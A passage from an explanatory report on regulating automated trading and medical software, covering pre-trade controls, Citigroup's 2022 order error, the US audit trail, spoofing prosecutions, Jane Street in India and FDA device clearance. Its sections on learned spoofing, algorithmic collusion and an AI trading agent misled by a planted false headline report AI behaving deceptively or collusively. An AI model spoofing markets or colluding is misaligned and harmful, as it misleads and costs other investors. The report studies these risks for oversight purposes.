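Exchanges also have software failures, which the Market Access Rule does not cover. Between 2011 and 2013, the SEC brought cases against the exchanges EDGX, NYSE and Nasdaq involving weak systems or poor oversight of them. At the time, exchanges followed a largely voluntary SEC programme, dating from 1989, for reviewing their technology.

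The SEC replaced it with Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity), which it proposed in March 2013, adopted in November 2014 and began to apply a year later. It covers exchanges, the larger alternative trading venues, clearing houses and FINRA. They must keep their systems secure and able to handle heavy trading, review them every year, and test their backup arrangements with member firms. They must also notify the SEC immediately of a significant failure, follow up in writing within 24 hours, and report important software changes every quarter.

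That duty to report gives the SEC regular information about software, which it does not get from brokers. Regulation SCI would not have covered Knight's router, although Knight handled more trading than some exchanges did. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending the regulation to the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### The European standard

The European Commission proposed MiFID II in October 2011, and firms had to comply from 3 January 2018. That was more than seven and a half years after the 2010 crash, although ESMA guidelines had called for similar controls since 2012. Article 17 requires firms that trade by algorithm to have risk controls that prevent mistaken orders and keep their systems from contributing to a disorderly market. A technical standard, RTS 6, sets out the detailed requirements.

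RTS 6 is more specific than the US rule. It names the five limits from the pension fund example (price, value, volume, messages and repeated execution) and requires hard blocks but leaves soft blocks optional. The trader responsible for the algorithm and an independent risk function must both watch trading in real time. Firms must test whether their systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. A firm that lets clients trade directly through its systems must apply its own controls to their orders, even if the clients have controls too.

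Each rule covers activity that the other does not. The US rule applies to every order a broker sends to a securities exchange or similar venue, whether a person or a program generated it. It does not cover futures, for which the CFTC proposed and later abandoned a rule on automated trading. RTS 6 covers futures as well as shares, but only when a firm trades by algorithm, so it excludes orders that people handle entirely by hand. This gap is fairly small, since ESMA regards professional trading without algorithms as the exception nowadays.

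### Citigroup's basket

The UK kept the European requirements after it left the EU, so they covered Citigroup's London trading firm on 2 May 2022, when one of its traders meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order to sell $444 billion. The mistake caused that day's sudden fall in Nordic share prices.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes a typing error by a trader who wanted to sell a basket of shares that followed an index. A tool for building such baskets was unavailable, so the trader used the order system directly and typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. The system read this as 58 million units of the index, each worth more than $7,600.

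The trader then checked the size in a field that normally shows the quantity multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down and the system had substituted a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked right for a sale of $58 million. Other fields displayed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, only the first 18 of which were visible without scrolling. A soft block on the value of the whole basket had triggered, but its message didn't give the figure because price data was missing. The trader overrode all the soft blocks with one click, then clicked "OK" on a final box that showed a total of about $196 billion.

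| Stage | Number of stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refused by the execution system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed an unexpected position and cancelled everything at 9:10 a.m. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4% below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million.

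The controls stopped well over half of the basket before any of it reached the market, and more soon afterwards. But the final sale was also small in large part because the trader had chosen an algorithm designed to spread sales over the whole day, which released only a small part of each order in the first 14 minutes. A program built to sell quickly could have done much more damage under the same controls.

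A hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since May 2013, but the bank never extended it to Europe. The London system had a hard block of $2 billion per stock, so a basket of 349 stocks could in theory total almost $700 billion without triggering it. Another control suspended sales of a stock after its price had moved by a set percentage. Citigroup had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020, and didn't review it again until after the incident.

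Human monitoring added almost no protection. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. Its staff were calling other desks and checking the news to find out why the market was falling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), a second team's system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

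Unlike the SEC with Knight, the PRA already knew that Citigroup had a problem, and had criticised the firm's controls repeatedly since 2018. In August 2020 it wrote to trading firms about the importance of hard and soft blocks. Citigroup replied the following March that it had weaknesses on all 11 points the PRA had raised and needed to take 59 actions to fix them. In January 2022 the PRA told the firm again that its preventive controls fell short.

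In May 2021 a Citigroup system generated more than a million child orders for a single client order, at about 600 a second, until staff cancelled it. The firm had asked its technicians to turn off a check that duplicated one elsewhere, but a software bug also turned off the protection against repeated orders. The fault stopped Citigroup's own alerts too, so an exchange spotted the problem.

By the end of May 2022, Citigroup had fixed most of the problems its internal auditors had found, and it kept the PRA informed throughout. But the case suggests that supervisors can identify a weakness years ahead and still fail to get the crucial part fixed in time. After the incident, Citigroup cut the $2 billion limit to $250 million within three days and added the missing basket limit within eleven.

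On 17 May 2024, just over two years after the event, the FCA issued a fine of £27.8 million and the PRA one of £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. Together the fines exceeded the trading loss, whereas Knight's penalty was a tiny fraction of its loss. The barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024), one of whose members advised the PRA, describes the case as the PRA's first enforcement under its algorithmic trading rules, which had by then been in force for more than six years.

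### What supervisors found when they looked

The May 2022 incident also led ESMA to examine how firms across the EU used pre-trade controls. It began with questionnaires, then launched a joint review with national regulators in January 2024 (ESMA, 2024). It announced the results in July 2025, seven years after the controls became compulsory. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reports that most firms had built the controls into their trading, but that their practices often diverged and were "not always robust".

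ESMA's February 2026 briefing addresses several weaknesses that the Citigroup case had exposed. Under the briefing, a block that a trader or trading desk can override does not count as a hard block, and dismissing a soft block should take some effort, such as retyping the order details. Firms should also review their thresholds regularly. The briefing warns that a series of small adjustments to an algorithm can add up to a major change that nobody has tested.

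The briefing is equally strict about algorithms that a firm buys or outsources. The firm remains fully responsible for complying with the rules, must help set the limits, and must be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. If the firm lacks direct control over a supplier's system, ESMA lets it rely on contractual promises for some technical requirements. These rules make it clear whom to punish, but they don't give the firm's staff the knowledge to spot a fault in someone else's code.

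The FCA's 2025 review of trading firms found that some firms using outside algorithms lacked a good technical understanding of how the supplier had developed them, and that firms relied on the supplier's own simulation tests. Many firms ran their pre-trade controls on internal servers, so an order that breached a limit could not leave them. But some firms had not clearly recorded who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff had only a weak understanding of how they worked. Knight Capital had similar gaps in its paperwork and reviews before its router failed.

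The FCA asked for attestations where it saw a need. These are formal statements from a firm that it has made or will make improvements. The FCA asked only two firms for them, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request. It had made no further data requests by then, but it replied only weeks after the review, so this is weak evidence of how it followed up later.

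ESMA's briefing is non-binding, and national regulators can depart from it without explaining why. ESMA produced it almost four years after the Citigroup incident. Citigroup had repaired its own limits in under two weeks, so the delay mattered mainly for other firms with the same weaknesses.

It is still unknown whether pre-trade controls have made serious errors rarer across the market. Knight and Citigroup are well documented because their controls failed, while successful blocks are usually not made public. At Citigroup, automatic blocks stopped hundreds of billions of dollars of mistaken orders in a single morning, which is some direct evidence that such controls work. The controls that let the rest through mostly depended on someone reading a warning or revisiting an old threshold. ESMA now expects firms to count how often each control triggers. Regulators could use those counts to compare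 firms and track errors over time, but ESMA's briefing asks firms to collect them only for their own reviews.

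## Tracing orders and punishing manipulation by algorithm

Trading halts and pre-trade controls act on orders within seconds. To punish a trader afterwards, investigators need to know who placed which orders, when, and why. In 2010, US regulators had difficulty even identifying who had placed an order. They now have a database that shows this, but it took 14 years to complete and does not show why a program traded as it did.

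### Why the 2010 investigation took months

The SEC and CFTC published their joint report almost five months after a crash that was largely over in half an hour. For futures, CFTC staff could use the exchange's records, which identified the account behind each trade. Share orders were harder to trace because one order could pass through several brokers and exchanges that kept records differently.

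Since the late 1980s SEC staff had sent brokers electronic requests known as "blue sheets". The replies named the customer, but as of 2010 they omitted the times of trades and any orders that never traded. FINRA ran a separate audit trail for some stocks, and the options exchanges had their own. Both trails came out of enforcement settlements. FINRA's dates from 1996, after economists noticed that Nasdaq dealers were avoiding quotes in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit margins wide.

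Staff had to convert these sources into one format and work out which records described the same order. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) calls the process cumbersome, complex and prone to error. Some sources had no identifier in common, so staff might have to match records by price, size and time. If two firms' clocks differed by a second, many orders in a busy stock could match the same record.

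### What the Consolidated Audit Trail records

The SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) on 26 May 2010, 20 days after the crash. The CAT covers US shares and stock options. Exchanges and brokers must report every event in an order's life, including its creation, each transfer to another firm, and any change, cancellation or trade. The SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* (2017) requires timestamps to the millisecond or finer and requires firms to report certain data by 8 a.m. the next trading day.

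When the pension fund's broker splits a purchase of 500,000 shares into 500 child orders, it reports the original order and every child order, and each exchange reports what it did with the orders it received. The CAT's operator uses identifiers in these reports to link them into what it calls a "daisy chain". An investigator can start with a single trade of 1,000 shares and follow the chain back to the fund's original order. A code for each customer also lets the investigator find the fund's trades through other brokers.

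In December 2022 the SEC said its staff had used Consolidated Audit Trail data to uncover an alleged $47 million scheme in which an employee of a large asset manager tipped off an associate about the manager's upcoming trades.

But the CAT does not cover futures, where the 2010 crash began. If the same crash happened today, investigators would soon have the share orders but would still have to combine them with separate records of the E-mini sale.

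The CAT also no longer holds investors' names. The SEC allowed the exchanges to leave out social security numbers in 2020 and most individuals' names and addresses in 2025, then made the removal permanent in January 2026. Staff who want the name behind a customer code must ask the broker, partly through the old blue sheets. The American Securities Association, a trade group for financial firms, had called the database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). The fear of hackers was reasonable, and removing the names only modestly hinders investigators who already have a suspicious trade to ask about.

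### Twelve years to build, and a fight over the bill

The SEC adopted the CAT rule in July 2012 but left the exchanges and FINRA to design, build and run the system. They filed a plan in September 2014 and replaced it five months later, and the SEC approved it in November 2016. In January 2017 they chose Thesys Technologies to run the database, and in February 2019 they replaced it with FINRA. Brokers started reporting in phases in 2020. In July 2024 the exchanges told the SEC that the CAT was fully in place.

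That was 12 years after the rule and more than 14 after the crash. A fairer end date for shares is September 2021, when FINRA retired its older trail because the CAT had become reliable enough to replace it. That was still over 11 years after the crash, while the first trading pauses took five weeks. The pauses required a few exchanges to change their own systems, whereas the CAT required competing exchanges and the whole brokerage industry to report in a common form, and someone had to pay for it.

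In 2016 the SEC estimated that the CAT would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges' initial budget for 2025 was over $248 million, partly because electronic trading had grown. The 2016 plan expected about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024. The SEC has since allowed savings, including shorter data retention and less processing (XBRL International, *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail*, 2026). The budget for 2026 is about $156 million.

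At first, the exchanges funded the CAT with loans. In 2023 the SEC approved a formula that split the CAT's costs for each trade equally among the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange or FINRA. But the exchanges could still try to pass their third on to brokers. The American Securities Association and Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, sued.

The challengers won on 25 July 2025, in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's *American Securities Association v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Securities Wins Case Over SEC Audit Trail Funding* (2025) reports that the court found the funding plan "arbitrary and capricious" but put its decision on hold to give the SEC time to respond. According to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System* (2026), the court objected that the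 SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass on their share and had left the CAT's actual costs out of its economic analysis, but it did not object to the division into thirds.

Brokers stopped receiving monthly invoices in November 2025. The company that runs the CAT for the exchanges warned that it might not be able to continue without a new funding model. In March 2026 the SEC approved a similar formula, with a new provision on fees passed directly to brokers and an end date of 31 March 2028. Eight days later, Citadel Securities and the American Securities Association went back to court, as the association announced in *ASA, Citadel Securities File Lawsuit Challenging SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail Funding Order*. The brokers' trade group SIFMA supported them in its *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026).

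On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the CAT itself and pay for it with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would send much the same data directly to the SEC or a body it appoints. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) lists supporters of public funding from both sides of the fee dispute, including SIFMA, FINRA, Citadel, Nasdaq and Cboe, and gives 25 January 2027 as the deadline for comments. The change would end the dispute, but Congress could then cut the budget of a system that regulators depend on.

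### How spoofing works

Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. The table below shows an invented example of an order book, which lists the orders waiting to trade in a share. A trader places a genuine order to buy 1,000 shares at $10.01, then adds two fake sell orders of 10,000 shares each.

| Price | Waiting orders before | Waiting orders after |
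|---|---|---|
| $10.06 | 900 for sale | 10,900 for sale |
| $10.05 | 800 for sale | 10,800 for sale |
| $10.04 | 500 for sale | 500 for sale |
| $10.01 | None | 1,000 to buy (genuine) |
| $10.00 | 600 to buy | 600 to buy |
| $9.99 | 700 to buy | 700 to buy |

Before the spoofer acts, 2,200 shares are for sale and buyers want 1,300. Afterwards, 22,200 are for sale and buyers want 2,300. Other traders' programs treat this as a sign that the price will fall. One that had been trying to sell at $10.04 instead sells 1,000 shares at $10.01, the best price available. The spoofer buys them and cancels the fake orders.

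The fake orders carried little risk because a buyer would have had to take 500 shares at $10.04 and another 800 at $10.05 before reaching any of them. The spoofer then does the same thing in reverse, offering the 1,000 shares at $10.03 and placing large fake orders to buy at lower prices. If a worried buyer pays $10.03, the spoofer makes two cents a share, or $20. A program that repeats this 500 times a day makes $10,000.

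### From conduct to punishment

US law already banned manipulation of futures prices before 2010, but prosecutors generally had to prove that a trader had intended to create an artificial price and had succeeded. The CFTC had won only one such case at trial in about 35 years. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 made spoofing in futures an offence in itself, defining it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The ban took effect in July 2011.

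Michael Coscia, who ran a small trading firm in New Jersey, started spoofing the following month. He used two programs to trade futures ranging from gold to soybean meal, and made about $1.4 million in under three months. In July 2013 he settled with the CFTC, the FCA and the Chicago exchange. US prosecutors charged him in 2014, and in November 2015 a jury found him guilty of spoofing and commodities fraud in the first criminal trial under the ban. A judge sentenced him to three years in prison in July 2016.

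Navinder Sarao, a British trader who worked from his parents' house in west London, was charged over the crash of 6 May 2010. His software kept several large sell orders in E-mini futures a few price steps above the market and moved them whenever the price moved. The CFTC alleged that these orders at times made up at least a fifth of all visible sell orders in the contract that day. But Sarao turned the program off minutes before the steepest part of the fall, so his share of the blame is uncertain.

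Police arrested Sarao on 21 April 2015, nearly five years later. The joint report had not mentioned him, although the exchange had questioned him in 2010 about his cancelled orders. An outside trader who had studied the market data brought the case to the CFTC as a whistleblower. Spoofing shows up in cancelled orders, which are missing from records of completed trades such as those Kirilenko and colleagues studied. Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing, and agreed to give up about $12.9 million in gains. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in prison and a year of home confinement, taking into account his autism and his help to prosecutors.

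JPMorgan's traders spoofed on a much larger scale. In September 2020 JPMorgan agreed to pay about $920 million to settle claims that its traders had placed hundreds of thousands of deceptive orders in precious metals and US Treasury futures between 2008 and 2016. The sum included a fine of $436 million, compensation of $312 million and repaid profits of $172 million. The CFTC had closed a five-year investigation of the silver market in 2013 without bringing a case.

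| Trader or firm | Start of conduct or key date | First public action against them | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coscia | August 2011 | Settlements, July 2013 | 1 year 11 months |
| Sarao | 6 May 2010 | Arrest, April 2015 | 4 years 11 months |
| JPMorgan | 2008 | Settlement, September 2020 | About 12 years |

The delay was longest for JPMorgan's traders, who worked largely by hand. Coscia used the most automated method, and his case was the quickest, perhaps because his programs left such a regular pattern. Automation alone therefore doesn't explain the delays. In every case, it took time to notice the pattern and prove the trader's intent.

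### Proving what a program intended

Traders cancel most of their orders in modern markets, usually for good reasons. A firm that offers shares at $10.04 will withdraw the offer if bad news makes $9.90 a better price. The appeals court that upheld Coscia's conviction in 2017 distinguished such cancellations from his by the trader's intent when placing the order. An honest trader is willing to trade unless something changes, while Coscia planned from the start to avoid trading on his large orders.

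Prosecutors could prove Coscia's intent because the programmer who wrote his software testified that Coscia had asked for large orders that would act like a decoy. The code cancelled these orders after a fraction of a second, or as soon as one began to trade. On the Chicago exchange, about 36% of his small orders traded, compared with less than 0.1% of his large ones.

Proving intent is harder when the defendant supplied the trading software but did not trade with it. In 2018 prosecutors charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had written software for Sarao that kept his orders at the back of the queue. The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy in 2019, the jury could not agree on the remaining charges, and prosecutors dropped the case.

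A program that learns by trial and error may have no equivalent of Coscia's instructions. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) put a trading program into a simulated market and rewarded it only for profit. The program learned that spoofing was the best strategy without any example or instruction. If a real firm's program did this, prosecutors could find the same lopsided pattern of trades and cancellations but might not find anyone who intended to deceive.

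The CAT would not settle the question. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents built on generative AI, points out that an audit trail shows what an agent ordered but no longer shows why. In the paper's invented example, someone plants a false headline about the chipmaker Nvidia. The agent stores the belief that the company's outlook is good, buys 2,000 shares two days later, and buys 1,000 more two days after that. An audit trail would show two ordinary purchases.

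Asking the agent for its reasons instead is risky, because its explanation may not match the process that produced the trade. Running it again may not help either, since such agents can decide differently on identical inputs. Ren and colleagues found no study that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. Most of the missing evidence is inside the firm, in records of what the agent read, what it remembered and which model version was running.

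### Is the firm's responsibility enough?

EU law depends less on intent. The Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, bans orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. A regulator can impose an administrative fine without proving intent to deceive, although the EU's separate criminal rules require intent.

Azzutti argues that this is still not enough. In *AI Trading and the Limits of EU Law Enforcement in Deterring Market Manipulation* (2022), he starts from the theory of deterrence, in which a penalty works only if

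probability of punishment × size of penalty > gain from the offence

Suppose a strategy earns €1 million and the fine is €5 million. If regulators catch one case in ten, the expected penalty is €500,000, and the strategy is still profitable. Azzutti thinks learning programs make punishment less likely because their strategies may not fit existing definitions of manipulation, it is hard to say which person is liable, and supervision is split among national authorities. He proposes a definition based on harm, liability shared among the people and firms involved, and rewards for private "bounty hunters" who find manipulation.

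Regulators can punish a firm without proving that anyone intended to manipulate the market. US futures law holds a firm liable for what its employees and agents do in their work, and brokers also have a duty to supervise. In the EU, firms are responsible even for algorithms they buy. RTS 6 requires them to monitor their own trading for signs of manipulation, and the Market Abuse Regulation requires them to report suspicious orders. A regulator can examine whether the firm tested the program and monitored what it did, which is much easier to establish than intent.

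This reply is mostly right for spoofing. Byrd also trained a second program to detect spoofing and used it to penalise the trading program, which then stopped spoofing and remained profitable, though less so. A firm that skipped such a check would have a poor excuse. The duty to supervise is weaker against a harmful strategy that nobody has described yet, because neither the firm nor the regulator knows what to look for, and it doesn't help when the conduct isn't clearly an offence.

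### Programs that learn to collude

Collusion is the best example. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2024), the economists Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated a market in which a few trading programs know an asset's true value. Others trade at random or for reasons unrelated to that value, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the total of all orders. The programs cannot send messages or see each other's orders.

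If the asset is worth more than its price, every program can profit by buying it. But heavy buying pushes the price up towards the true value and shrinks the profit on each share. The programs would earn the most as a group if they all bought modestly. Each program can increase its own profit by buying more, though, and in ordinary competition they all do.

The programs use Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each keeps a running estimate, Q, of the long-term profit from every order size in every market situation. After each trade it updates the estimate:

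new Q = (1 − *α*) × old Q + *α* × (profit just made + *ρ* × best Q in the next situation)

Here *α* sets how quickly the program learns, and *ρ* sets how much it values future profit. The program usually picks the order size with the highest Q but sometimes tries another at random.

One can measure collusion by where profits fall between full competition and a perfect cartel:

collusion index = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

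If competing programs would earn 100, a cartel would earn 120, and the programs actually earn 114, the index is 0.7. In the simulations, profits stayed well above the competitive level, and the programs reached them in two ways.

When there was little random trading and prices were not very efficient, the programs learned to punish one another, much as members of a cartel do. An unusually large price move was a sign that some program had bought too much. The others then traded aggressively for a while, which cut everyone's profits, before returning to modest orders.

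Heavy random trading hid this signal, yet profits stayed high because of a flaw in how the programs learned. When a large order lost money through bad luck, the program lowered its estimate of how profitable large orders were and rarely tried them again. The estimate therefore stayed too low, even though large orders were usually profitable. When good luck pushed an estimate too high, the program kept using that order size and soon corrected the error. Over time all the programs drifted towards cautious orders, and their trading resembled a cartel's although none of them was responding to the others.

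Other investors lose in both cases, because prices reflect less information and trading becomes more expensive. But the simulations show only that collusion can happen. The programs were few, simple and alike, and they learned over a very long time in a market whose basic rules did not change. Real firms redesign their programs constantly, and a firm that noticed its rivals trading cautiously could make money by trading more. Collusion that depends on the flaw in learning seems especially fragile, since a firm would profit from fixing the flaw.

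If it did happen, the law would be hard to apply. US competition law bans agreements between competitors, and EU law applies only if they have coordinated in some way. Firms that separately bought similar software have made no agreement. Making each firm liable for its program doesn't solve this, because no single program has done anything unlawful. Investigators may also lack evidence like the recorded telephone calls that Nasdaq dealers left in the 1990s.

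### India's case against Jane Street

The dispute over Jane Street, a New York trading firm, shows how hard it can be to distinguish manipulation from ordinary trading, even when the regulator has records of the orders. On 3 July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) barred the firm from Indian markets and seized about $567 million in alleged unlawful gains.

SEBI's main example is from 17 January 2024. It alleged that Jane Street bought about $525 million of bank shares and related futures that morning, which held up an index of Indian banks, while building a position worth about $3.9 billion in index options that would gain if the index fell. Later in the day it sold the shares and futures, and the index dropped. Jane Street lost about $7 million on the shares and futures and made about $88 million on the options.

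Jane Street called this basic index arbitrage, which means trading on a gap between two prices for the same thing. It said the options implied a higher value for the index than the shares did, so it bought the cheaper shares and sold the index through options. Such trades help bring the two prices together. SEBI's best answer is that the options position was more than seven times as large as the share purchases, while an arbitrageur normally keeps the two sides roughly equal. That suggests a bet on a falling index, though it doesn't prove that the firm bought the shares to mislead anyone.

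SEBI began looking into the trades in April 2024, after press reports of a lawsuit in New York in which Jane Street accused two former employees of taking a valuable Indian options strategy to a rival. As with Sarao, the lead came from outside the regulator's surveillance. SEBI acted within 15 months of those reports, partly because it can impose interim measures before a full hearing.

Jane Street deposited the money, and SEBI lifted the trading ban later in July 2025. The firm then appealed, arguing that SEBI had withheld documents, including earlier reviews that had found no manipulation. In September 2025 the Securities Appellate Tribunal told SEBI to respond and to postpone its own hearing in the meantime. This order was procedural and did not decide the manipulation charge.

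### Surveillance by AI

Regulators are now using AI to find suspicious trading sooner. In 2022, FINRA described how it used deep learning, which trains large networks of simple calculations on examples, to look for manipulation. CFTC chairman Michael Selig has said that his agency is building AI to police markets (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*). *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reports that agencies also use AI to monitor firms' exposures and communications.

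These tools should help most with familiar offences. Past spoofing cases provide examples to train on, and the CAT contains far more orders than any human team could read. Traders' chat messages have often helped prosecutors prove intent, so software that searches communications could save months of work. But a trading program that discovered spoofing by itself would leave no such messages, and surveillance systems have no confirmed cases of learned collusion in securities markets to train on.

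## Approving medical software and its later changes

Securities regulators rarely see a trading program before it runs. The FDA reviews most of the medical software it regulates before sale, but it usually checks only whether the product is equivalent to an older one. In the early 1980s, a dangerous machine passed this test and reached hospitals.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. AECL installed five in the United States and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the case from lawsuits and regulators' files.

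The machine treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons. For deeper tumours, it fired a far stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. An operator who chose X-rays by mistake could move the cursor back and change the entry to electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction that the operator finished within that time. When that happened, the machine moved the target out of the way, as electron treatment required, but left the beam at X-ray strength.

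An older model, the Therac-20, had the same software error. A physicist in Chicago noticed that its fuses blew whenever new students practised on it, and traced this to how they edited their entries. Nobody was hurt, because separate circuits stopped the beam. AECL had left many such safeguards out of the Therac-25 and relied on software that a single programmer had adapted from earlier machines. AECL's 1983 safety analysis did not cover programming errors, yet it put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion. Decades later, Knight Capital made a similar mistake by keeping old code after moving the step that had made it safe.

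The FDA had required only a premarket notification for the Therac-25, the process now known as 510(k) clearance. The machine did the same job as accelerators already on sale. The most important difference was that it lacked the hardware safety interlocks of the earlier Therac-20 and relied on software instead.

The FDA first learned of two overdoses in Tyler, Texas, from the state's health department. It declared the machine defective on 2 May 1986, three weeks after the second Tyler overdose but 11 months after the first known overdose, in Georgia. AECL began fixing the software error that had caused the Tyler overdoses, but in January 1987 a different software error caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington.

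According to Leveson and Turner, the head of the FDA's radiological products division then wrote that its staff could not possibly find every way the software might fail. In February the agency asked AECL to tell hospitals to stop routine treatment and demanded a hardware lock that would keep the beam off unless the target was in the right place. This was a sound response to software that nobody fully understood, because the lock worked whatever the error was. Leveson and Turner call the FDA's work impressive once it became involved, given how little experience it had with such faults.

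The FDA published its first draft policy on software in September 1987 and revised it in 1989. *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) explains that the policy treated both the software inside machines and some stand-alone programs as medical devices. Vincent Brannigan, a professor at the University of Maryland, had told Congress in 1986 that FDA staff seemed to regard software as "some kind of new bedpan". He accepted that a program inside a machine was part of a device, but doubted that the law covered one that only gave advice about a patient. The FDA never finalized the draft and withdrew it in 2005. For most of that time, it regulated software through non-binding guidance and the ordinary regulatory routes for devices.

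### How a 510(k) review works

Suppose a company builds a program that marks possible tumours on chest scans for a radiologist to check. A 510(k) review of the program would have five steps.

1. **Intended use.** The company states what the program is for, who will use it and on which patients. Here it helps radiologists find lung nodules in adults.
2. **Predicate.** The company names a predicate, an already marketed device to which the FDA will compare the new one. The predicate must have the same intended use, so an older nodule-marking program would do.
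3. **Technological differences.** The company lists how the two products differ. The predicate may use hand-written rules and the new program a neural network. Such a difference is acceptable unless it raises different questions of safety and effectiveness.
4. **Performance data.** The company shows that the new program is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. It might run the program on 400 stored scans that experts have already read, and report how many nodules it found and how often it raised a false alarm.
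5. **Decision.** The FDA clears the program, puts the application on hold while it asks for more information, or finds that the program is not equivalent.

The 510(k) route is the fastest and least burdensome, and it often requires no clinical trial (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025, *FDA Oversight*). If the FDA finds that a device is not equivalent to one already legally marketed, the company can make a de novo request or apply for premarket approval.

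In a de novo review, the FDA judges whether the new device's benefits outweigh its risks and sets special controls for its type. Later products can then use the device as a predicate. In April 2026, for example, the FDA granted a de novo request for neuropacs, software that helps doctors tell Parkinson's disease from similar conditions on brain scans, as Innolitics' *April 2026* (2026) reports. Premarket approval doesn't rely on a predicate, so the maker must prove that its own product is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials.

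Almost all AI-enabled devices have taken the easiest of these routes. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, published in September 2025, covers the 691 devices on the FDA's list from 1995 to 2023.

| Route | What the maker must show | AI-enabled devices, 1995–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Substantial equivalence to a predicate | 668 (96.7%) |
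| De novo | Acceptable risk for a new type of device | 20 (2.9%) |
| Premarket approval | Safety and effectiveness of the product itself | 3 (0.4%) |

The earliest device on the list, from 1995, was PAPNET, which used neural networks to recheck cervical smears for abnormal cells and was one of the three with premarket approval. The total had reached about 1,450 devices by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. Most of the growth is recent. Kim counts 18 authorisations in 2016 and 235 in 2024. The share cleared by 510(k) has hardly changed, at 84 of the 86 devices authorised from April to June 2026 (Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026)).

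### From one predicate to the next

In February 2018 the FDA granted Viz.AI's de novo request for ContaCT, a program that checks brain scans for a blocked artery and alerts a stroke specialist if it finds one. The company's evidence included a study of 300 stored scans. The decision created a new class II device type for software that moves urgent scans up the queue.

Six months later the FDA cleared Aidoc's BriefCase, which looked for bleeding in the brain instead of a blockage, with ContaCT as its predicate. Aidoc then used its own products as predicates for later versions. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists one BriefCase clearance that extended the software's use from radiologists to other medical professionals, another for a version trained on more data, and a third for a retrained program that flags broken ribs.

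Each of these steps is small and fairly easy to defend. But the 300 brain scans behind the first decision don't show how well a program finds broken ribs, so the soundness of each later decision depends on the new data submitted for it.

AI can also first appear partway along a chain of predicates. Wu and colleagues describe an update to a Siemens program for CT scans that used deep learning instead of conventional image processing to separate out bone. Siemens cited the previous version as the predicate.

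An equivalence rule can also miss a slow decline in performance, because it compares each product only with an earlier one. Suppose an original program finds 90% of tumours, and the FDA accepts any successor within three percentage points of its predicate. If each new product used the one before it as its predicate, the next four could find 87%, 84%, 81% and 78% of tumours and all pass, although the last would miss more than twice as many as the original. The FDA has no such fixed allowance, and most makers want their products to improve, but a slow decline is still possible.

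### The evidence behind clearances

In the newest study, published in August 2026, Lunde and colleagues linked only 34 of 1,357 authorised devices to a registered trial. Most of the trials were small, with 25 of the 34 enrolling 500 people or fewer. Nine reported results for any subgroup of patients, only three of them by race or ethnicity. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

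*The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, from June 2026, covers 545 published studies that tested radiology products. Of these, 77 (14%) gave both the number of patients in a demographic group and the product's results for that group. Those 77 studies covered 52 products. Research is concentrated on a few products, with 34 of the 545 studies covering the most-studied one.

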